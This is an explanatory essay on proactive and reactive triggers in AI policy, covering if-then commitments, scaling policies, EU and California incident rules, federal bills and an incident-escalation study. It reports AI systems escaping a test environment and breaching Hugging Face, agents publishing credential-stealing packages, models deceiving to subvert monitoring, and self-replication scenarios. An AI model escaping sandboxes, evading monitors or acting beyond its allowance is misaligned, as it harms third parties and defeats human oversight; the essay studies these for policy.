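# Acting before or after harm: proactive and reactive triggers in AI policy

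## Background: AI policy that depends on evidence

Much of AI policy is conditional. A company or government writes down in advance what evidence would call for a precaution and what the precaution would be, then watches for that evidence. Such a rule is called an if-then commitment. If the evidence appears, the developer must have the stated safeguards in place before releasing the AI system or developing it further. The evidence that activates the commitment is called the trigger.

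These rules apply mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. A developer builds such a model by adjusting its weights, an enormous set of numbers, until the model performs well across many tasks. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's permission and retrain it to remove its built-in restrictions. A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, and in this setting usually of whether it can do something dangerous. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, such as blocking dangerous answers, protecting the weights from theft or delaying a release. Catastrophic harm has no agreed definition, but writers generally use the term for events on the scale of a severe pandemic or an attack with a weapon of mass destruction.

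People who work on AI policy disagree about how close such harm is, and the evidence that might settle the question comes slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

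A conditional rule can partly get around this disagreement. Suppose one official expects that within two years a model will be able to guide an amateur through building a biological weapon, and another expects that no model ever will. They will disagree about requiring expensive security today, but they may well both vote to require it if a model turns out to have the ability. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Holden Karnofsky (2024) presents this as the main political attraction of the approach, because the first official expects the rule to bring important safeguards soon and the second expects it to cost little more than some testing.

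Under the compromise, the two officials still have to agree on where the line lies and on what would show that a model has crossed it. Karnofsky concedes that testing will probably never fully rule out a dangerous ability, so people who think the risks are huge and imminent are unlikely to find the framework cautious enough. It is also unlikely to suit people who doubt that weighing the costs and benefits of a new technology in advance is ever useful.

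### Karnofsky's rule and its parts

In Karnofsky's formulation, if an AI model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment, development or both if necessary to have them ready. The risk of delay gives the developer a reason to start on the safeguards well before the capability arrives. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, said its own policy had this effect, because several of its teams had to step up hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting the policy's next level in time.

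Karnofsky has a stake in the subject. He worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and he discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure through her to both Anthropic and OpenAI. He built his example separately from any one company's policy so that commercial and legal considerations would not shape it.

The example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make one, and fewer still would also want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would greatly increase the number of people able to make one. Karnofsky therefore sets the capability threshold, which he calls a "tripwire capability", at the ability to interactively advise a malicious actor so that the actor has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He roughly describes this actor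 as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise in the field, and suggests that a "substantial" chance might mean anything above 10 percent.

Karnofsky left "catastrophically damaging" undefined in that paper, but returned to it three months later in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024). There he looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage to society, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. He also limited the method to risks that are hard to guard against, because if a cheap precaution is enough, a developer can take it as soon as the risk seems somewhat plausible, without needing a trigger. He arrived at six candidate thresholds. Besides advice to amateurs, they cover help for state weapons programmes, cheap mass persuasion, two kinds of cyber capability and the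 automation of AI research.

In Karnofsky's account, the ideal test of whether a model is near the threshold would give determined people without relevant training basic equipment and access to the model, then measure whether they could produce and release a weapon more often than a control group without the model. An experiment with this structure is called an uplift trial. Nobody can run the ideal version, since it would involve making and releasing real weapons, but researchers can approximate it with harmless stand-ins, such as a pathogen that poses similar laboratory challenges but does not spread between humans. These trials are still slow and expensive. Another design replaces the AI with a human expert who advises novices over a chat channel. It doesn't test any particular model, but it shows where novices get stuck, and researchers can use the transcripts to build faster automated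 tests.

Most evaluations at the time of Karnofsky's paper were much simpler, such as sets of questions about chemistry and biology. Answering these questions is strictly easier than coaching someone through the whole project, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a competent adviser, but a model that does well may or may not be one. Once models start to pass such tests, Karnofsky proposes using "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model passes even those, no remaining practical test could show that it is safe, and he argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of the dangerous capability and act accordingly.

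Evaluations mostly measure how close a model is to the level judged dangerous, so a developer can leave a buffer by setting the trigger below that level. Under its original policy, which Karnofsky quotes, Anthropic planned to test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) and aimed for a buffer worth a sixfold increase. A model that fell just short of the trigger at one test would have at most four times the effective compute at the next, so it would still be below the level judged dangerous.

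The "then" half of the example has two requirements. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined actor from getting the dangerous advice out of it, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Both are needed because users can often "jailbreak" a model, using patterns of dialogue that get it to answer requests it was supposed to refuse, and even a model immune to this would offer little protection once someone had stolen the weights and trained the refusals away. To check the first requirement, Karnofsky suggests red-teaming, in which a dedicated team tries to elicit the forbidden behaviour and certifies the safeguards only if it fails. For the second, he points to guidelines from the research organisation RAND on the level of security needed against different kinds of thief. A developer that cannot meet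 both requirements should not deploy the model or even store it, which in practice probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear. The rule would also affect companies that publish their weights, since anyone who downloads them can remove most safeguards. Karnofsky leaves open whether the benefits of open models would outweigh the risk in a given case.

Enforcement is the least developed part of the example. Company policies in 2024 provided for informing the board of directors and stated an intention to commission outside audits. Karnofsky did not expect this to be enough. He sketched a sequence in which voluntary commitments would spread for a year or two, formal industry standards and third-party audits would follow, and regulators would then write into law whatever had proved workable, perhaps as soon as two years or so after he wrote. He also recognized that a company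 that keeps such a promise may lose ground to one that never made it. One remedy is an escape clause. Under wording drafted by METR, a developer may continue if others are moving ahead with comparably dangerous models, provided that it has exhausted its other options and openly declares that its own work is no longer safe.

### Origin and spread

The practice predates Karnofsky's paper by about a year. METR introduced it in 2023 as the "responsible scaling policy", where scaling means building larger and more capable models. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (METR, 2023) defines this as a policy that specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue until the protections improve. METR already expected that voluntary commitments would not contain the risks adequately.

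Anthropic published the first policy of this type on 19 September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said that perhaps the policy's most notable feature was a commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company's ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Level 2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities that were not yet practically useful, and level 3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook. In December 2023, OpenAI published a test version of its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from "low" to "critical" in four categories of risk.

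If-then commitments gained academic support in 2023, when Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, urged the major companies to set them out promptly. The commitments would tie specific safety measures to specific "red-line" capabilities and be open to independent scrutiny. The paper proposed them as a measure to use until regulation was in place. *Science* published it in 2024, which gave the term "if-then commitments" a wider audience.

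On the first day of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu.ai. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* records that each company promised to publish a framework setting out what level of severe risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. In the extreme case, the companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

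Regulators can also impose this structure on companies, and some lawmakers have begun to. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes two examples. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, asks developers to define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 obliges large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that includes their thresholds for catastrophic risk. In both cases the public authority calls for thresholds but lets the developer choose them. Countries could go further and agree by treaty to halt certain training within their borders once a model reached a shared threshold. The closest step at the Seoul summit was a ministerial statement in which 27 nations agreed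 to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

Companies have adopted frontier safety frameworks quickly. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least twelve companies with one, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe if-then commitments as a key part of these frameworks. They also report that the commitments had some practical effect in 2025, when several developers applied heightened safeguards to new models as a precaution, either because an early-warning alert had gone off or because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Only a year earlier, Karnofsky had written that the best models did not seem close to crossing one.

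The frameworks vary in how much of the full if-then rule they contain. By METR's count in December 2025, all twelve published policies described deployment safeguards and eleven covered the security of model weights, but only nine contained capability thresholds. All nine included a condition for halting, but only six provided for halting both deployment and development. The other three policies described safeguards without clearly stating what would trigger them. Bengio and colleagues add that the frameworks rarely state risk thresholds as explicit quantities, as the aviation and nuclear industries do, and that outsiders have so far rarely assessed whether companies comply. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from an advocacy group, found that companies had since published fuller frameworks but judged that these still had "weak teeth". It recommended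 that Anthropic reverse part of the 2026 version of its policy.

Those criticisms concern how well companies have carried out if-then planning, but another complaint is about the idea itself. In *Proactive If-Then Safety Cases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Helm-Burger says he has heard if-then planning called "inherently reactive", a charge he disputes. A conditional rule requires no safeguards until its condition is met, so if the condition is an attack, the safeguards come too late to prevent it. But a government could choose either "if a model has helped someone build a weapon" or "if a model could help someone build a weapon" as the condition. Whether the complaint is fair to a particular rule therefore depends on which kind of evidence triggers it.

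## What separates a reactive trigger from a proactive one

A reactive trigger fires only after the harm that a rule addresses has occurred, while a proactive trigger fires on evidence that the harm has become possible or likely. Helm-Burger illustrates the difference by writing a reactive rule and a proactive rule for each of three risks.

For AI-assisted bioweapons, his reactive rule requires proof that a bioweapon has done substantial harm and that its makers could not have created it without AI. Governments would then introduce controls to make a repeat less likely. His proactive rule requires only an uplift trial in which people helped by an AI system create a dangerous weapon and the control group fails to. The first response might be just a larger, more realistic study, and restrictions would follow once the government knew how big the problem was.

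Another risk he describes is rapid self-improvement, in which an AI system does the research that makes AI systems better. The reactive rule applies after a group has built a system that improved itself faster than the group could have improved it directly, and the result surpasses the best existing models or algorithms. The proactive rule applies as soon as a system shows many of the key skills needed to automate AI research. It would require careful oversight of the system and limits on access to it, but not necessarily a ban.

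The last pair concerns unauthorised self-replication, where an AI system keeps itself running outside any person's control. Under the reactive rule, authorities could halt such a system only after it had escaped human control and done significant harm, perhaps by breaking laws to obtain resources. Under the proactive rule, they would act when a system demonstrated in tests many of the skills needed to survive and copy itself.

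In these rules, "harm" can mean simply the event a rule exists to control. The rule on self-improvement is reactive because it applies once the self-improvement has happened, whether or not anyone has suffered from it.

Helm-Burger concedes that the reactive versions would be "a really easy sell" to most people and most governments. An official who doubts that AI will ever help anyone build a weapon gives up nothing by promising to act after an attack. A proactive rule, however, requires somebody to pay for tests before there is any evidence of a problem. Helm-Burger still prefers the proactive versions because he thinks the first harm of each kind could well be unacceptably large.

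The reactive bioweapon rule also requires proof that the weapon's makers needed AI, which can be hard to establish because a real attack has no control group. Investigators might find that the attackers had consulted a chatbot and still be unable to tell whether they would have succeeded without it. An uplift trial measures how much AI helps by comparing people who have it with people who don't. Waiting for harm therefore produces much better evidence that the danger is real, but not always better evidence about what AI contributed.

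### From forecast to catastrophe

A catastrophe develops over time, and policymakers can attach a trigger to any point in that development, so not every trigger is clearly proactive or reactive.

| Evidence | What it might look like for an AI-assisted bioweapon |
|---|---|
| Forecast | Researchers predict that models will be able to coach an amateur within two years |
| Computing power used | A developer trains a model with more than a fixed amount of computing power |
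| Capability | Novices with the model's help clearly outperform a control group |
| Observed dangerous behaviour | The developer discovers that its released model has given a user real help with a weapon |
| Near miss | Police arrest a group that used the model, before it releases anything |
| Limited harm | A release makes a few dozen people ill |
| Catastrophe | A release starts a severe pandemic |

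Triggers further down the table rest on evidence that is harder to dispute, but they leave less time to act. Events don't always follow this order. An arrest might be the first sign of a capability nobody had tested for, and a model might never produce a near miss. Computing power is an unusual trigger because it reveals little about what a model can do. Lawmakers like it because developers can calculate it before training starts.

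Whether a trigger counts as reactive or proactive depends on which harm the rule is about. A government that acts after a few dozen people fall ill is reacting to a poisoning, but it may still be acting in time to prevent a pandemic. The theft of a model's weights is a completed harm under a rule against theft, but an early sign of harm under a rule about weapons.

Whether a trigger comes before or after harm also doesn't determine the kind of measure it sets off. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) sort measures by whether they prevent harm or respond to it. They place licensing, testing before release and restrictions on capabilities towards the preventive end, and incident reporting towards the responsive end. But a government could introduce licensing, a preventive measure, the week after an attack, which would make the trigger reactive. It could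 also require companies to report near misses and use those reports to prevent something worse.

### Bans, proof of safety and liability

Some rules that operate before harm have no trigger. Article 5 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) prohibits certain uses of AI outright, including some forms of social scoring. The prohibition applies without a test result or an incident because legislators have already decided that these uses are unacceptable, whereas an if-then commitment leaves that decision open until there is evidence.

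Licensing and proactive triggers may both involve testing a model before release, but they differ in what happens when the tests are missing or inconclusive. A conditional rule lets a developer go ahead unless evidence of danger appears, whereas the approach in *Affirmative safety* (2024) requires the developer to first convince a regulator that the risk is below a set level. The paper offers 1 in 100,000 as an illustrative limit for the risk of AI-enabled biological weapons becoming a major threat to global security. The approach follows the nuclear industry, where reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. An AI developer could make a comparable case with evidence from the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, although the paper acknowledged in 2024 that research on internal workings had not yet produced anything that would add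 much.

The contrast matters more because tests often give unclear answers, so the choice of default can decide the outcome. Under a badly written conditional rule, a developer could proceed because it had not tested its model for a dangerous ability and so had no evidence of danger. Karnofsky's proposal partly closes this gap, because a developer whose model passes the hardest practical tests would have to assume that the danger is real. The burden of proof then moves to the developer. A proactive trigger can therefore set the threshold for a licensing regime, in which developers need no proof of safety until their models cross the threshold and a great deal after that.

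Liability compensates victims after an injury, and Curl and Rozenshtein point out that the prospect of paying damages also gives companies a reason to prevent injuries. But a damages award makes one defendant pay for one harm, while a reactive trigger brings in safeguards specified beforehand, which can also apply to companies that had no part in the incident. Liability is also weakest as a deterrent to the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has.

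### How the EU and California define an incident

Both the EU and California have laws that combine proactive and reactive triggers, and the reactive ones appear mainly in the definition of an incident that a company must report. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "serious incident" under the AI Act as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is reactive on its face, except that a breach of rights might be discovered before anyone has suffered a tangible injury.

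Two separate duties depend on that definition, one in Article 73 for high-risk AI systems and one in Article 55 for the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (2025) expressly leaves out the duty for general-purpose models. The definition fits those models poorly, as the Institute for Law & AI explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. Lawmakers had drafted the Act for AI systems with a specific purpose. They added the chapter on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and never adapted the definition.

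In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of the Act's four outcomes, LawAI considers only serious harm to property plausibly relevant, and "property" there seems to mean physical objects. Read literally, then, the Act did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

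OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, and LawAI argues that it was right to. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, including a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, and the code of practice has similar wording. But neither document binds companies or courts. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident from May 2026, in which its agents flooded a registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The term "serious incident" is reactive as written but much more proactive as the Commission reads it, and companies can choose which reading to follow until a court decides.

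The AI Act's other duties for these models apply whether or not an incident has occurred. They cover models with "systemic risk", which includes reasonably foreseeable effects as well as actual ones. The Act ties this risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetical steps), a threshold the model can cross long before it injures anyone. The developer must then evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks.

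California's law has the same split, with a more demanding definition of an incident. The enacted text, the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
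- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test for that behaviour, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

This law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

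The condition on stolen weights is the strangest of these. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would have no duty to report it under that heading until someone died or was injured. The developer would also have to know that the theft led to the death or injury, even though the thief would be running the model on computers the developer cannot see.

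The law requires a developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours, instead of the usual 15 days, if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. But theft and loss of control count as critical safety incidents only after someone has been harmed, so until then the developer does not have to warn anyone that harm is imminent.

Only deception can qualify without any harm. LawAI doubts that this helps much, since a developer cannot confidently judge whether a model's behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". After the Hugging Face breach, a California executive order called for recommendations on a new definition that would cover such cases. LawAI proposes making several events reportable as soon as they happen, whether or not harm results. These include unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model's circumvention of its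 developer's controls and an autonomous cyberattack. A developer can observe all of these, which leaves little room to argue about whether the trigger has been met. LawAI would also make near misses reportable and require companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they do not benefit from failing to look for them.

SB 53's other provisions are much more proactive. The law covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Besides complying with their published frameworks, these large developers must release summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk by the time they deploy a new model. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risk from using models internally, normally every three months. These duties apply before anything has gone wrong.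 LawAI notes, though, that a company can limit what the state learns from the quarterly summaries by assessing the risk less thoroughly.

The computing threshold may not stay useful either, because developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing power. LawAI expects models below 10^26 operations to overtake today's frontier in the near future. Public data do not show whether the internal OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was above that threshold. A trigger that is easy to measure can still fail to catch dangerous models if the link between the measurement and the danger changes.

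### Three federal proposals

In early December 2026, members of Congress were considering three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that all three share a basic structure, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would establish evaluations for advanced AI and the government could block dangerous models. Officials could therefore act on an assessment of danger without having to show that someone had already been harmed.

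Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to pure licensing, since a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations for checks.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Its most unusual provision would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop frontier models. Such a limit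 could take effect before any model had shown a dangerous ability, so it belongs near the top of the table above, alongside forecasts and computing power.

The same draft has triggers much closer to the harm. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors' announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes mandatory incident reporting and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues report that the emergency power would be available almost at once, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the law would rely mainly on the power that requires the most alarming evidence.

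Federal drafters have also reconsidered what counts as an incident. According to Policy Gradients, a technology policy publication, the FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the state laws and finds that its definition of a "critical safety incident" did not require actual harm. However, the draft's definition left out models that deceive their developers, the only case in which California's definition requires no injury.

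### Testing escalation rules on ten incidents

Researchers can read a rule's definitions closely to find where it is likely to fail, and they can also apply the rule to cases. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops a framework for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, drawing on AI law and fields such as public health and finance. It then applies the framework to ten incidents to see which ones it would flag.

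An assessor applies the framework's eight criteria in order. The first two are whether AI played a causal part and whether the case falls outside the rules, as military uses often do. The third is whether the case calls for immediate escalation because it involves help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the removal of model weights, or a developer's loss of control. The fourth is whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents, in which case the assessor should judge them together. The next three are how severe the harm is, whether containing it requires several countries to cooperate, and whether permanent damage in one country would affect others. The last, for harm that was narrowly averted, is whether the episode revealed a weakness that other systems share. The result is "escalate", "alert" (sharing information or offering support), or "discard".

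For every incident, the researchers asked whether the framework would have led to escalation and, if so, at which criterion and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied the details, such as the number of countries affected or the data available from the developer, to find where the result would change. Five of the incidents ended in escalation, two in an alert and three in a discard.

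The framework worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear. In one espionage campaign, a Chinese-linked group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against critical infrastructure in several countries, and the case went straight to escalation. A near miss also produced an alert. Security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm followed, but Gomez and colleagues judged that an attacker with the same access could have caused severe or catastrophic harm.

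If discarding the alleged ricin plot was a failure, it is the most instructive one. Indian authorities had disrupted a suspected plan to use the poison. Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already had some knowledge of toxicology. The framework includes a criterion for weapons assistance that requires no harm, but an assessor has to establish AI's causal role before reaching it, and the case was discarded.

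Discarding the case may have been correct, since an AI rule should not apply if AI had nothing to do with the plot. But an assessor outside the company often cannot tell whether it did. If the accused did use a chatbot, the developer would probably hold the best record of what it told them. Gomez and colleagues call this general problem "detection asymmetry", meaning that AI developers hold almost all the early evidence and have the least institutional incentive to report it. A trigger meant to act before harm achieves little if the proof it requires is available only afterwards, or only to the company.

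The other discarded cases involved military targeting systems, which fell outside the framework's scope, and an allegation that OpenAI had failed to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. In the OpenAI case, the company's systems were a possible way to detect the threat rather than a cause of the harm.

Drawing on these cases, Gomez and colleagues set out three conditions that together justify escalation before harm:

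- the window for intervening is narrow
- severe, irreversible harm is highly likely if nobody acts
- no single party can see both the route to the harm and the harm itself

Stolen weights clearly meet two of the conditions for a proactive trigger. A thief can copy the files within moments, and nobody can recall them. The developer sees the theft but not what the thief does next. It is less clear that severe harm is highly likely, because some thieves might only want a powerful model for free. Even so, requiring the developer only to tell the authorities is a small burden, and it seems hard to justify delaying that requirement until someone is injured.

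The main precedent comes from infectious disease. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, as Gomez and colleagues describe them, a country must always report smallpox, SARS or a new type of influenza that spreads between people, however few cases it has. The comparison is slightly loose because a patient with smallpox has already been harmed, so the WHO's trigger is proactive only with respect to an epidemic. The framework's criterion for weapons assistance applies earlier, before anyone has been harmed. In both cases, experts decided in advance which events are too dangerous to judge by the damage so far.

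Ten incidents are a small sample, and the people who designed the framework also applied it. They acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different results. The exercise is good evidence that particular wordings can miss particular cases, but it cannot show how often that would happen in practice. The ten cases illustrate the design argument behind the three conditions but do not prove it.

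### When it is better to react

For many harms, waiting is sensible. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that preventive rules require lawmakers to predict what will go wrong, which is hard with a technology that has so many uses, and that rules based on bad predictions tend to be too broad. Responding afterwards lets society learn from real cases and adjust. This works best when harm develops slowly and can be undone. It works badly for an attack on critical infrastructure or a fabricated video released days before an election, because a remedy would come too late. Reactive rules also leave the initial losses with victims, who may lack the money or knowledge to seek compensation, whereas companies pay first for preventive rules and usually pass the expense on to consumers.

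Harms that build up from many small incidents are the clearest candidates for reactive triggers. Karnofsky grants that they are a poor fit for commitments made in advance. No single chatbot conversation marks the point at which emotional dependence becomes a public problem, so there is no obvious threshold to write down. A threshold is also less necessary, because if the early cases are small, a government can study them and still act before most of the damage is done.

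A reactive trigger can respond to many small harms only if somebody adds them up, and current incident rules make this difficult. California's definition of catastrophic risk refers to a single incident, which excludes harm that adds up across many small ones. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft Great American AI Act omitted that restriction. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, whose users at one point were generating about 6,700 sexualised images of people without their consent every hour. Any one image might rate 2 or 3 on the researchers' five-point severity scale, but they rated the whole pattern 4 or 5. Their framework captured the case only because it lets an assessor group incidents with a common cause, an idea they took from EU rules that require banks and other financial firms to group related computer failures.

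Grouping is not enough when the harm is continuous. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. They call this a "standing condition". A trigger that fires whenever such harm exists would fire permanently, and officials would soon learn to ignore it, but if it never fired, they would miss a serious problem.

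One proposed solution is tolerance-based monitoring, which is borrowed from finance. Banks expect to lose some money to fraud every month, so they track the losses against a baseline and escalate when the total exceeds a preset tolerance. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm, such as a sudden jump in the share of users showing signs of psychosis. This trigger is reactive because people are already suffering when it fires, but it shares the main virtue of an if-then commitment, which is that the threshold is set in advance.

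For this kind of trigger to work, companies would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI reports risk factors for psychosis, mania and suicidal thinking. Anthropic analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", and found it to be severe in fewer than 1 in 1,000 interactions but increasingly common between late 2024 and late 2025. The two measures overlap but aren't the same, so they can't be added together. Companies would then need to monitor continuously instead of publishing occasional snapshots, as they do now, before anyone could set a sensible tolerance. Gomez and colleagues expect that a reliable baseline will take sustained data collection, probably across several developers. Without these steps, each company in effect chooses its own baseline, and a harm that was already widespread when counting began could pass for normal.

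## The argument that the first harm may come too late

Reactive triggers suit harms that start small. The main argument for proactive triggers is that some AI harms may not. Set out in full, it has five premises:

1. Some AI harms could be catastrophic the first time they occur.
2. Nobody could undo such a harm or compensate for it.
3. Society cannot rely on smaller harms of the same kind to come first and prompt a response.
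4. Usable signs of the danger exist before the harm.
5. Acting on those signs costs less than the expected loss from waiting.

Premises 1 to 3 show only that waiting is dangerous. All three could be true of a danger that gives no warning sign, and a proactive trigger for that danger would never fire. Premises 4 and 5 are needed to show that a proactive trigger is the remedy. If premise 4 were false, a worried government would have to rely on measures that don't depend on a sign, such as a ban, a licensing regime or general disaster preparation. If premise 5 were false, waiting would be the better choice despite the danger, as it is with many risks that people accept.

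### Whether a first harm could be catastrophic

Much of the argument appears in the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risks* (2002) classifies dangers by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or to limit its potential drastically and permanently. His examples include a genetically engineered virus and a badly programmed superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than people.

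Bostrom could cite a real accident with a virus. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice unintentionally created a form of mousepox that killed all unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus doesn't affect people, but the episode suggests that a single project can produce something far more lethal than anyone intended. The case for premise 1 is strongest for weapons of this type. Whether a release kills a few dozen people or millions depends heavily on how well the pathogen spreads from person to person, and an attacker's first release could spread well.

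The best-known objection comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It treats AI as a general-purpose technology that will change society gradually. It describes catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system causes a disaster by acting against the intentions of its developer or user, as a "speculative risk". Narayanan and Kapoor use this term for a risk that might in fact be zero, where further research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and more measurements resolved the uncertainty.

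Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would hand important decisions to an AI system that had not proved reliable on smaller ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the instruction literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it controlled anything important.

Bostrom's paper contains an answer to the point about speculation. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time, because people have to decide based on what they know. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that for AI nobody knows enough to put a number on the risk. Forecasters have no set of similar past events or precise model to work from, and their estimates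 often differ by orders of magnitude.

That is a good reason to distrust any particular probability of AI catastrophe, but premise 1 is only that some harms could be catastrophic, so the lack of a reliable probability matters much more to premise 5. The asteroid example also fits a proactive approach rather well, because astronomers settled the matter by observation years before the possible impact in 2032. On biological weapons, the two authors accept that the risk is real but disagree about the remedy. They object to calling it an AI risk, arguing that information about such weapons is already widely available online and that the same controls on materials and equipment work whether or not an attacker uses AI.

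### Harm that leaves no second attempt

Bostrom considers a reactive approach to existential risks, in which people see what happens, limit the damage and learn from experience, "unworkable": "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." He argues that attitudes to risk developed through repeated experience of wars, epidemics and industrial accidents, which humanity as a whole survived. He concludes that existential risks require foresight and a willingness to make sacrifices for prevention before any harm occurs.

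Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute apply the same reasoning to superintelligence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the forum post *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the book compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a larger reward, but nobody can see where the ladder ends, and the top rung explodes and kills everyone. Yudkowsky had already written in the *Time* magazine article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that nobody would learn anything from a failed first attempt at superhuman AI, because everybody would be dead.

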